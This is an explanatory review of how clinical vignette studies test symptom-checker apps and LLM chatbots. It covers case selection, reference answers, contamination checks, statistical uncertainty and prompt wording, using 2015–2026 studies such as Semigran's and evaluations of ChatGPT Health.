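# Reliability of chatbot-based symptom checkers: evidence from clinical vignette studies

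## Symptom checkers, chatbots and the vignette method

A symptom checker is software that takes a layperson's symptoms and suggests possible causes, how urgently to seek care, or both. Such websites and phone apps have existed for well over a decade. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have asked the same questions of chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. To test how reliable the answers are, researchers mostly use clinical vignettes, which are short written patient cases with reference answers. Every system or person tested gets each case in the same form. The researchers compare each reply with the reference answer and report the percentage that match. That percentage depends on the chatbot, but also on which cases the researchers chose, how they worded the question and what they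 accepted as correct.

### Older apps and chatbots

The older apps use questions that their makers fixed in advance. The user picks a main complaint from a menu, say "headache", and taps through answers about onset, severity and other symptoms. In the simplest design, the answers determine a path through a decision tree, so a "yes" to sudden onset may lead to advice to call an ambulance. Other apps use a table of probabilities showing how common each condition is and how often each symptom occurs with it. The software multiplies the figures for the symptoms the user reports and ranks the conditions by the result.

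Some tools give general information without assessing the individual user. Healthy Children, a website that several studies have included, lists advice and common diagnoses for a single complaint. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) kept it in their sample for comparison but noted that other researchers leave such tools out.

Chatbot users type whatever seems relevant, in any order, instead of choosing from a menu. The model composes a reply from patterns it learned in training. It can name any condition that appeared in its training text, and it may ask a follow-up question or answer straight away. A general chatbot acts as a symptom checker when a user describes a symptom, although it was not designed for that purpose.

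Symptom-checker apps often require details that the vignette does not contain, so the tester has to guess or skip the question. A chatbot accepts free text, so the tester can paste in the whole case. However, it replies in prose that someone must interpret, and the same input can produce a different reply the next time. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, proposed a standard procedure for these tests but listed the variability of LLM output as an open question.

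### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. In total, 34% use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons on the questionnaire. Only about half of US adults use chatbots at all, and half of those users turn to them to work out symptoms (detailed results, Pew Research Center, 2026).

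The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Company figures are higher but less specific. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day. That count includes questions about insurance and bills, so it does not measure symptom checking. For comparison, Wyatt's medical journal editorial *Fifty million people use computerised self triage* (2015) put the number of people using the older tools at 50 million.

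### Diagnosis, differential diagnosis and triage

Suppose a 52-year-old woman develops a severe headache while unloading her shopping. It peaks within a minute, she vomits, and her neck feels stiff.

The diagnosis is the condition that explains her symptoms. Here it might be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst bulge in an artery. Nobody can establish that from the description alone, so a doctor starts with a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms at a given stage. For this headache, the list would include the haemorrhage, a tear in the wall of a neck artery, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, meningitis and migraine. The list changes with new information. A scan that shows blood around the brain would make the haemorrhage almost certain, while a history of twenty similar headaches,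 each building up over an hour, would have put migraine first from the start.

Triage is advice on how urgently, and where, to seek care. For this woman, the right advice is to seek emergency care immediately. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference answer, such as "see your doctor this week". Over-triage is advice more urgent than the reference answer, such as sending someone with a common cold to an emergency department. Under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money and takes up a place in the queue, though these effects add up across millions of users.

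Researchers score diagnosis and triage separately because a reply can get one right and the other wrong. Several conditions on her list need immediate hospital care, so a reply that wrongly puts migraine first may still send her there. A reply could also, in principle, name the haemorrhage but advise her to wait until Monday.

### What a vignette shows and what it leaves out

Written up as a vignette, the same case might read:

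> A 52-year-old woman has had a severe headache for two hours. It began suddenly while she was unloading shopping and reached its worst within a minute. She has vomited twice and her neck is stiff. She has high blood pressure and smokes. She has never had a headache like this before.
>
> Reference answer: subarachnoid haemorrhage; emergency care.

Researchers had long used cases like this to test doctors, and software made for doctors, before they turned to tools for the public. Every system gets the same case, so a difference in scores cannot come from a difference in patients, and the researchers know the correct answer in advance. Bad advice in a test harms no one, which matters most for emergencies, the cases researchers most want to test. Vignettes are also quick to run, which helps when companies update their software every few months.

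The drawback is that vignettes are less realistic than what patients type. The woman in the vignette volunteers exactly the details that matter, in clear sentences. A real person in that state might type "awful headache and feel sick, what can I take". Schmieding and colleagues warned that vignette studies may overestimate accuracy for this reason, and cited earlier work in which laypeople who entered symptoms into the apps agreed poorly with one another.

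Vignettes also differ from the cases users bring to symptom checkers. Kopka and Feufel observed that clinicians mostly write them after the diagnosis is known, and often with the test results available. Some describe problems that few people would look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which anyone who has had them will recognise. The mix of urgent and trivial cases rarely matches real use.

The reference answer can also be more definite than the facts justify. When symptoms first appear, before any scan or blood test, more than one diagnosis or level of urgency may be defensible, but studies usually count only one as correct.

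A vignette study shows what advice a system gives but cannot show whether the user would follow it. It may also give a chatbot less information than the chatbot would have in actual use. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot, which would give it much more background than a one-paragraph vignette.

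### The 2015 study and its 2020 repeat

Most of this research builds on *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which tested 23 free English-language symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. The cases came from medical teaching materials and similar sources. Fifteen needed emergency care (a blood clot in the lung, for instance), 15 needed a doctor but not an emergency department (a middle ear infection), and 15 needed only self-care (a viral cold). Two physicians independently rated the urgency of each case and then discussed their disagreements. Someone not otherwise involved in the study entered the cases into the checkers.

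The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of 770 evaluations and among their first 20 suggestions in 58%. These figures are their top-1 and top-20 accuracy, where top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k diagnoses named. Triage advice was right in 57% of 532 evaluations, but accuracy fell with urgency, from 80% for emergencies to 55% for the middle group and 33% for self-care cases. Individual checkers' triage accuracy ranged from 33% to 78%.

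The apps were more accurate on urgent cases because they were cautious. Most errors were over-triage, and one app, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time. An app that does this gets every emergency in this set of cases right but scores only 33% overall, so a high score on emergencies means little without the same app's results on minor cases such as colds.

Five years later, Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 symptom checkers on the same 45 vignettes. They kept the reference answers but added details that the newer apps were likely to ask for, such as when the main complaint began. A research assistant without clinical training entered all the vignettes between June and December 2020.

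| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps giving triage advice | 15 | 22 |
| Triage accuracy, median app | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| Emergencies recognised, median app | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| Other cases correctly kept out of emergency care, median app | 82.1% | 93.3% |
| Over-triage errors for each under-triage error* | 2.82 | 1.11 |
| Correct diagnosis first, median app | 35.5% | 45.5% |

*Only apps that could also recommend self-care: 11 in 2015, 17 in 2020.

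The 2015 triage result appears here as 59.1%, although the original study reported 57%. Both are correct, because 57% pools all the evaluations and 59.1% is the median app's score. Anyone comparing a new chatbot result with "the 2015 figure" should check which of the two it is.

The fall in overall triage accuracy, from 59.1% to 55.8%, is too small to be strong evidence of a decline. Each of the 45 cases accounts for 2.2 percentage points, so the gap amounts to fewer than two cases per app. The set of apps had also changed, since only eight of the 15 from 2015 were still available. The median among those eight rose slightly, from 55.9% to 58.3%. The data support only the conclusion that triage had not noticeably improved.

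The drop in recognised emergencies means that, in a set with 15 emergencies, the apps went from catching about 13 to catching about eight. Schmieding and colleagues found a similarly low figure, 61.5%, in data that a separate Australian team collected in 2020 on 36 apps and a partly different set of cases. The newer apps sent fewer people to hospital needlessly but missed more who needed to go, and their pattern of errors had become more like that of laypeople without an app.

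The gain in diagnosis is less certain. In the Australian data, the median app put the correct diagnosis first in 34.3% of cases, about the same as in 2015. The 45 vignettes had also been public for five years by 2020, so developers could have trained their apps on them. In the 2020 test, apps still gave the wrong triage advice in 88 of the 234 evaluations (38%) where they put the correct diagnosis first.

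Schmieding and colleagues considered their study's greatest limitation to be that one person, who was not a native English speaker, had entered all the cases. Later researchers could address this, and the procedure has since become more careful.

### The steps of a vignette study

The order below broadly follows Kopka and Feufel, whose framework concentrates on triage, with additions for diagnosis and for chatbots.

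1. Define the use and the users. "Should I go to the emergency department tonight?" calls for different cases from "What could this rash be?"
2. Choose or write the cases. Kopka and Feufel suggest at least 45, and admit that the number is pragmatic: one person can enter that many in a reasonable time.
3. Fix the reference answer for each case before any system sees it, preferably with two panels of physicians who settle their disagreements by discussion.
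4. Decide in advance how every possible reply maps onto the scoring categories, for instance whether "go to an urgent care clinic" counts as emergency care.
5. Try the cases on a few systems and reconsider any that no system solves or that stronger systems fail more often than weaker ones. A case that physicians can solve may stay in, however hard it proves.
6. Put each case to each system under a written protocol. With apps, at least two people should enter every case. With chatbots, the tester records the model version, the date and the exact wording, and repeats the question because the reply may vary.
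7. Score the replies. For free text this takes an adjudicator, a person or model that decides how a reply is to be scored, and a rule for near misses such as "brain bleed" where the reference answer is "subarachnoid haemorrhage".
8. Calculate the results: overall accuracy, accuracy at each level of urgency, under-triage and over-triage, and, where the reply lists several diagnoses, how well that list matches the reference list.
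9. Repeat the test with details missing, or with ambiguous or misleading descriptions, to see how much the score depended on a tidy case.
10. Give the best systems to laypeople and measure what they decide to do. If they decide better with the tool than without it, move on to a clinical trial with real patients.

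## Choosing the cases and fixing the reference answer

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage advice and found that the accuracy of one symptom checker, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8% across studies. The studies differed in several ways, but the reviewers rated the choice of cases as the area with the highest risk of bias. Most studies used invented, clear-cut cases, and only five used real patients.

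### Teaching cases and cases written by doctors

Published teaching cases are easy to obtain and come with an answer that somebody has already checked. Semigran and colleagues built their 45 vignettes largely from such material. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, 2024) used 400 vignettes, which three doctors compiled from medical websites and training material, including some for the US licensing exam.

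Examiners write a case to test whether candidates recognise a condition, so they include the clues that lead to the answer and leave out most of the stray complaints that real patients mention. Exams also test a wide range of diseases, and 44.5% of the vignettes in Hammoud's set describe less common ones. A system that handles colds and back pain well therefore probably scores lower on this set than it would on its users' cases. Hammoud works for Avey, whose app came first of the six tested. He published the cases and the results, which lets others check them but also lets developers train on the answers.

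The hardest teaching cases are the Case Records in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital where an expert hears a patient's history and first test results and reasons towards a diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The 300 cases in *AI Consilium* (2026) have a median length of 1,036 words, about twenty times the length of the headache vignette above. *AI Consilium* also warns that the Case Records favour unusual and difficult cases, so scores on them do not show routine performance. A chatbot that fails half of them may still be reliable on sore throats. Scores can also overstate how well a chatbot would work for people at home, who would not have the test results included in the cases.

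Doctors can also write new cases, which lets them include rare emergencies, change one detail at a time, and keep the answers off the internet. As with most vignettes, though, the writer already knows the diagnosis. The ten scenarios in a University of Oxford study of lay users and the cases used to test ChatGPT Health were new, whereas the MSD Manual cases discussed later are published ones.

Changing one detail at a time can also create problems, because symptoms and patient characteristics occur together in patterns. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack at 85 and a panic attack at 20. An author who swaps the ages to test whether the chatbot responds differently may also need a new reference answer.

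### Cases from real patients

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues proposed taking cases from people who are deciding whether to seek care. They downloaded two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions. They drew posts at random to fill quotas, so that complaints such as joint pain, lumps and skin problems appeared about as often as people enter them into a symptom checker. They rejected posts that needed a photograph, contained blood values that laypeople rarely know, or came from someone who had already seen a doctor about the problem. After reading 526 posts, they had 45 cases. They corrected typing errors and units but otherwise kept the patients' wording. Two doctors independently rated the urgency of each case, then agreed on an answer.

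These cases represent people who are well enough to write a post. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024) reports results for only two emergencies among the 45 cases. The selection also removed posts with too little detail to judge, although a chatbot user could send one. The two doctors saw only the post, so their reference answer could not take into account what the patient turned out to have. Hospital records can supply the outcome, but they cover only people who went to hospital and are written in a clinician's words.

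### How case mix moves the score

The same study compared how five chatbots performed on the new cases and on Semigran's 45. All five, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were openly available in late 2023. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, as explained below the table.

| Average triage accuracy | Semigran's cases | Cases from patients' posts | Semigran's cases, reweighted to the new mix |
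|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Symptom-checker apps | 48.9% | 67.8% | 52.0% |
| Chatbots | 57.8% | 67.6% | 67.0% |

The reported accuracies imply that the new set, unlike Semigran's with its 15 cases at each level of urgency, has two emergencies, 30 cases that need a doctor but not an emergency department, and 13 that need only self-care. On Semigran's cases the chatbots were right on 66.7% of emergencies, 88.0% of the middle group and 18.7% of self-care cases. With the new mix, those same three figures give

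(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 = 67.0%.

The chatbots scored almost exactly that on the new cases. The change in the mix of cases is therefore enough to explain their ten-point gain, since the new set has twice as many of the middle-group cases that they usually get right.

For the apps, the mix of cases accounts for only about three of the 19 points. The patients' own wording may explain some of the rest, but the testing also differed. The older app results come from the 2020 repeat, which had one tester. The new ones date from the winter of 2023–24, when two people entered the cases and a case counted as correct if either of them got the right advice. Only the chatbots were tested on both sets in the same week, with the same prompt.

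The ranking of the apps changed too. Drugs.com fell from first to seventh, and NHS 111, the British health service's online triage tool, rose from eighth to joint first. Someone using a ranking to choose an app should therefore check which cases the ranking was based on.

A study that reports accuracy at each level of urgency lets readers repeat this calculation for their own patients. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) provide weights with the cases in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*. They took a random sample of 50,000 assessments from 3.2 million in the German on-call medical service, grouped similar ones by computer, and made one vignette for each of the 514 groups. Each vignette's weight is the number of assessments in its group, so failing a vignette with a weight of 200 counts ten times as much as failing one with a weight of 20.

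Even so, the weighted set does not match the population exactly. Women make up 70.9% of it, compared with 57.4% of the original sample, and cases that can wait more than 24 hours make up 7.7% instead of 14.0%. Each vignette has the typical features of its group, so features that are in the minority in most groups tend to disappear.

Removing cases also changes the mix of easy and hard ones. All five chatbots got the same nine of the 45 Reddit cases wrong. Under test theory, such cases should be dropped because they cannot separate better systems from worse ones. But dropping them would raise the score of a chatbot with 30 correct answers from 67% (30 of 45) to 83% (30 of 36), even though the chatbot had not improved. Kopka and Feufel kept the full set for chatbots.

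### Cases from reported triage errors

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) based its vignettes on real cases that had gone wrong. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that caused, or could have caused, serious harm. The researchers found 146 triage cases in the reports from 2010 to March 2021. They discarded 77, mainly because the reports held too little structured information, and turned the other 69 into vignettes. Seven doctors then played the patient and entered every vignette into a symptom checker that most Swedish regions use. The checker follows fixed rules and is not a chatbot, but the same vignettes could be used to test one.

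The symptom checker gave the right level of urgency in 356 of 390 trials (91%). Its advice was at least as urgent as the reference answer in 94% of trials, a measure the researchers call safety.

Real errors are a good source of cases because they show where triage can hurt someone, but they are mostly urgent. Of the 390 trials, 294 concerned patients who needed care immediately, so an app that always sent people to hospital, as iTriage did, would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. The result also does not show that the symptom checker is better than the telephone service, because the researchers picked cases that the telephone service had got wrong and left out the far larger number that it got right.

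The researchers left out cases with extremely atypical symptoms because they reasoned that nobody could have prevented those errors, although patients with such symptoms still call. After the test, they removed another 93 trials because a vignette was too vague or a doctor had added or omitted symptoms. They checked wrong results for these mistakes more closely than right ones, which could have raised the score.

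The reference answer and the symptom checker's medical logic both came from the Swedish national triage guideline. The test therefore mainly measures how faithfully the software applies that guideline to a patient's answers. The authors' affiliations include the company Platform24 Healthcare.

### Cases written by a language model

A language model can write cases faster than doctors can check them. How far to trust these cases depends on which parts of them the model had to supply.

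Seidel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write each vignette from a list of questions and answers and told it to add nothing. In 50 vignettes, with 761 question-answer pairs, they found one invented statement, four distortions and 24 omissions, 21 of which concerned the same routine question. GPT-4.1 therefore mostly reproduced the answers it was given, but those answers were less sound, because for 388 of the 514 vignettes an algorithm had assembled them from what was typical of a group of patients, without copying any one patient. Medical experts who looked at the vignettes found contradictory timelines and conflicting risk factors. The team plans a full review by doctors, who will also set the reference answers.

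Rewriting a published case is riskier, because the source contains the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn reports of skin disease into vignettes without the diagnosis. In a second pass, the same model flagged 457 of the 1,538 candidates (30%) for revealing the diagnosis. The check also kept only cases where the model's own answer matched the published diagnosis. This removes faulty cases, but probably also some sound ones that language models tend to get wrong.

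When a language model writes the whole case, the test may become trivial. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works through a medical guideline as a series of yes-or-no questions, and used a language model to write the vignettes from the same series. One of the prompts included an instruction to state the patient's diagnosis. The resulting note describes a woman with a sudden severe headache, gives the results of her brain scan and spinal fluid test, and states that she had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Such a note can be used to test whether software follows a guideline, which was the study's purpose, but not whether it can diagnose. All 99 back-pain vignettes called for a referral, so a system that referred everybody would have got them all right. Clinicians checked 30 of the 323 vignettes.

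In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ChatGPT drafted both the cases and their reference diagnoses. A physician then approved the diagnoses without correcting any. This method may be adequate for measuring clinicians' trust, as the study did. In a test of chatbots, however, the reference answer would be a chatbot's opinion, and a doctor who sees a plausible diagnosis next to a case may accept it even if she would not have thought of it herself.

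*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, reports that generated cases can include stereotyped patients, unrealistic timelines and names that do not fit the patient's background. Fluent writing makes such faults harder to spot. In one of the reviewed studies, students' satisfaction with the cases did not match the experts' view of their accuracy and safety.

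### Contamination

If a chatbot's training text contained a test case and its answer, the chatbot may repeat the answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Semigran's often reused vignettes carry this risk for chatbots, as they did for the apps. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues point out that a model might also find published solutions through a web search during the test, so testers should record whether search was on.

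The usual way to check whether a model's score is inflated by cases it saw in training is to compare its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) did this for OpenAI's o1-preview on NEJM cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). This result is only weakly reassuring because the percentages imply just 34 later cases, and with so few, the data would be compatible with a true drop of 20 points.

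Larger sets do show a drop in scores on cases from after a model's training cutoff. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned recent case reports into chains of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly ten points less on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set, though the largest fall was only about four points. Neither result isolates contamination, since a model may also fail a new case because it has not learned of a new treatment. That explanation is less plausible for the cases symptom checkers usually handle, because the signs of an illness such as appendicitis do not change from year to year.

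The comparison only works if the dates are right. Chanda and colleagues wanted reports that first appeared in 2025 or later. They checked when each report first became public, including as an online preview or preprint, and found that 96 of the 1,372 reports (7%) dated 2025 or later had been public before 2025. The question format must also stay the same. In their study, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on older public questions and 77.1% on the new cases, but the older questions were multiple choice and the new ones needed free-text answers, so the gap is weak evidence about contamination.

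A second check is to keep some of the cases private. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) released 30% of its cases and held back 70%. It also tested two deliberately contaminated systems to show what cheating would look like. One was given the public cases and answers in its prompt, and the other was trained on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A similar gap in a tested chatbot would suggest that it had already seen the public cases, provided that the two groups of cases are equally difficult.

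Researchers can also search known training text for passages from the test cases. According to *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), a match is only circumstantial evidence that a particular model trained on the case. Finding no match also proves little, because companies rarely publish their training data. For a new study, it is safest to write or collect fresh cases and keep the answers offline until testing is over.

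### Kinds of reference answer

In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman has had pain under her right ribs for four hours. It began after a heavy dinner, she feels sick, and she had two shorter attacks last month. A chatbot replies that the most likely cause is a peptic ulcer, followed by biliary colic (pain from a gallstone that blocks the outlet of the gallbladder) and gastritis. The table shows four ways to score this reply.

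| Reference answer | Result for the reply |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis: a scan the next day shows acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder | Wrong, even if all three suggestions count |
| A panel's agreed answer: two doctors read the description and settle on biliary colic | Wrong on the first suggestion, right within the first three |
| The union of three doctors' lists: biliary colic, cholecystitis, peptic ulcer, gastritis, pancreatitis, hepatitis | All three suggestions are on the list, and they make up half of it |
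| A range of acceptable first answers: biliary colic, cholecystitis or peptic ulcer | Right |

A single confirmed diagnosis is the most objective standard, and the NEJM cases have one. It can be unfair to a symptom checker, because the diagnosis may depend on a scan done after the conversation. It is also limited in scope. *AI Consilium* used the published diagnosis to judge the models' diagnoses, but did not treat it as a complete answer on what to do for the patient.

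A panel works from the same information as the chatbot. Kopka and colleagues' review found that most studies had two or more doctors rate the cases separately and then discuss their differences. Others went straight to discussion, let the authors decide, or relied on one triage nurse. Separate ratings are worth the extra work because they show how often the doctors disagreed. The more they disagreed, the weaker the evidence that a chatbot was wrong when it departed from the reference answer. Hammoud instead accepted a vignette if at least five of seven outside doctors approved it, but those doctors were judging an answer that the authors had already written.

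The union of several doctors' lists suits a test of the differential diagnosis, but the result depends on how many doctors contribute. Suppose the first doctor had listed only biliary colic, cholecystitis and peptic ulcer. Against that list alone, the reply's coverage (the share of the reference list that it includes) and precision (the share of its own suggestions that are on the list) are both 67%. With all three doctors' lists, coverage falls to 50% and precision rises to 100%, although the reply has not changed. A union also includes every odd suggestion, unless the researchers require at least two doctors to name a condition.

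A range of acceptable answers is the most realistic standard for urgency. Ilicki and colleagues used a single level on a five-level scale and suggested that a range might be more useful because patients' answers vary so much. For the woman with the pain under her ribs, doctors might accept both "see a doctor today" and "go to the emergency department". Like any reference answer, the range should be set in advance, or researchers will tend to widen it to fit the replies. It should never include advice with a level of urgency so low that it could harm her.

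Researchers want enough cases at each level of urgency, but they may have to choose the cases before they have agreed on how urgent each one is. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* dealt with this by using a telephone protocol for nurses to assign each case a provisional urgency, selecting cases on that basis, and setting the final reference answers later.

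### How many cases

Suppose a chatbot gets 47 of 48 cases right, or 97.9%. Another 48 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The simplest formula fails near 100%. For 47 of 48 it gives an upper limit of 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, its limits are

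[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 47 of 48, p is 0.979, the middle of the interval is 0.944 and the half-width is 0.053, so the interval runs from about 89% to 99.6%. For 34 of 48 (70.8%), the middle is 0.693 and the half-width is 0.125, so the interval runs from about 57% to 82%. A chatbot that scores 34 of 48 could therefore be wrong in anywhere from about 18% to 43% of cases.

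For a score near 70%, it takes roughly 80 cases to narrow the confidence interval to about ten points either side, and more than 320 to narrow it to five. The minimum of 45 cases that Kopka and Feufel suggest in their framework will show only large differences. They recommend a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many cases are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

Uncertainty should be calculated separately for emergencies, because case sets often contain few of them. A system that recognises all 15 emergencies in Semigran's set has a Wilson interval with a lower limit of 80%, so it might still miss one in five. A system with no misses would need to be tested on at least 73 emergencies to put the lower limit above 95%. The Reddit set has only two emergencies, so a perfect score on them gives a lower limit of 34%.

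A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. If every case comes from a textbook, adding more textbook cases will narrow the interval, but it will still estimate accuracy only on textbook cases.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Because a chatbot's replies vary, testers often put each case to it several times. Five runs of 48 cases produce 240 replies, but they do not amount to 240 cases. If the chatbot misreads a case once, it will probably misread it again, and the second failure adds little information. The effective sample size is

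n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of replies, m is the number of runs per case, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between replies to the same case. If ρ is 0, every reply counts in full. If ρ is 1, all runs of a case agree and the effective sample size is simply the number of cases.

With ρ at 0.7, the 240 replies carry as much information as 240/3.8, or about 63, independent replies. If 170 of the 240 are correct, an analysis that treats them as independent gives an interval of 65% to 76%, while the effective sample size gives 59% to 81%. More runs would barely narrow the interval, because with 48 cases and this ρ the effective sample size can never exceed 48/0.7, or about 69. Repeated runs are still useful for showing how consistent the chatbot is.

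The same problem arises when several people enter one vignette. In the Swedish study, all 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes, which were under-triaged in five, six, seven and seven of their seven trials. The published interval for safety, 91% to 96%, was calculated as if the 390 trials were independent. Sixty of the 64 vignettes had no under-triage, and the Wilson interval based on vignettes instead of trials is 85% to 98%.

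In the comparison between Semigran's cases and the Reddit cases, five chatbots gave 225 answers to the Reddit set. The statistical model allowed for differences between chatbots but not between individual cases. The nine cases that no chatbot solved account for 45 of the roughly 73 errors, so the reported p-value of 0.03 for the chatbots' improvement makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

When two chatbots answer the same cases, the analysis should compare them case by case. Suppose chatbot A gets 40 of 48 right and chatbot B gets 34. McNemar's test uses only the cases that one chatbot gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest do not help to tell them apart. If A solves six cases that B misses and B solves none that A misses, the exact test gives p = 0.03, so a difference this large would be unusual between equally good chatbots. If A solves ten that B misses and B solves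 four that A misses, the totals are still 40 and 34, but p is 0.18. A standard test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.15 both times. Researchers should therefore publish each chatbot's result for every case, since readers cannot work out the paired results from two percentages.

McNemar's test takes one answer per chatbot and case. Mixed-effects logistic regression suits repeated runs, and Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used it in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* to compare conditions. They ran 61 NEJM cases 20 times under each condition, which gave 1,220 replies per model. The regression estimates the odds of a correct reply from the condition and a separate term for each case, called a random intercept. This term lets a hard case lower the expected score under every condition, so the regression does not treat 20 failures on that case as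 20 independent pieces of evidence.

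## Putting the case to the chatbot: wording, answer format and urgency advice

Once researchers have fixed the cases and the reference answers, they decide what the chatbot reads and how it can reply. The woman with pain under her ribs could be described in a paragraph in a doctor's words or in two lines in her own. The chatbot might answer freely, ask her a question first, or have to choose one of four lettered answers. In 2026 these choices were central to a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a health service OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT, after a study reported that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

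### App or programming interface

Testers can type cases into the app that the public uses, or use a program to send them to the underlying model through the company's application programming interface (API). Only tests in the app show what users get, because the company adds its own instructions, safety filters and features to the model. ChatGPT Health, for example, can show a banner that links to a suicide-prevention hotline, which a test of the model alone would miss. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) entered 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts 16 times each, and the banner never appeared for ten of them. For one patient, it appeared with all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but with none when the message also included normal laboratory results.

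The app gives testers little control, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not choose the model or its settings, and OpenAI can update the product at any time. Through an API, testers can specify the model version, fix the settings and send thousands of cases automatically. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*) put 112 psychiatric vignettes to 15 chatbots through APIs in March 2026. When they tried to repeat some failed requests in August, two of the models were no longer available, and six of the 1,680 replies stayed missing. Counting those six as errors raises the share of under-triaged emergencies from 5.5% to 6.7%, so researchers should report how they treat missing replies.

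### The wording of the message

Vignettes in a doctor's wording mostly test a chatbot's medical judgement, while those in a patient's wording also test whether it can find the facts in an everyday description. The ChatGPT Health vignettes mix the two styles. They are written in the first person, under headings such as "My situation", but give exact durations and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values.

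Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite these vignettes as patients might put them. In one, "urinating a lot" became "peeing a lot", and a table of blood results became a few sentences that mention "something called the anion gap". They told the model to keep every fact and add none. A doctor who compared all 60 rewrites with the originals still found eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency, and the team replaced them. Without such a check, a difference in scores could come from changed facts rather than changed wording.

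A language model also wrote the psychiatric study's messages, which have a median length of 564 words and contain everything needed for triage. Most people would type far less. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had a different model write the messages, average accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points, so which model wrote them made little difference as long as the facts were complete.

General instructions sent with the case can matter more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the 60 cases right with this instruction and 86.7% when the message asked only for an answer letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7% with the instruction. The gap between the two models therefore grew from five points to 23, although each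 figure with the instruction comes from a single run and the answer options had slightly different labels. A ranking of chatbots under one prompt partly reflects which models that prompt suits.

### Several messages, questions, search and reasoning

A single complete message is the easiest format to standardise, but in real use details often emerge over several messages, and their order may affect the advice. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested triage with information that arrives in steps and reports that the models rely too much on the main complaint and give too little weight to later information. A good score on complete messages may therefore not carry over to a conversation.

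If the chatbot may ask questions, someone has to answer them. *ELICITED* (2026) used a language model to simulate the patient. Questions about the details of symptoms made up 12% to 22% of all questions, depending on the chatbot, so each chatbot based its advice on different information. That is realistic, but a wrong answer may then come from a question the chatbot failed to ask or from poor judgement of the facts it had. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, and consider this the most important experiment still missing from the field, including their own work.

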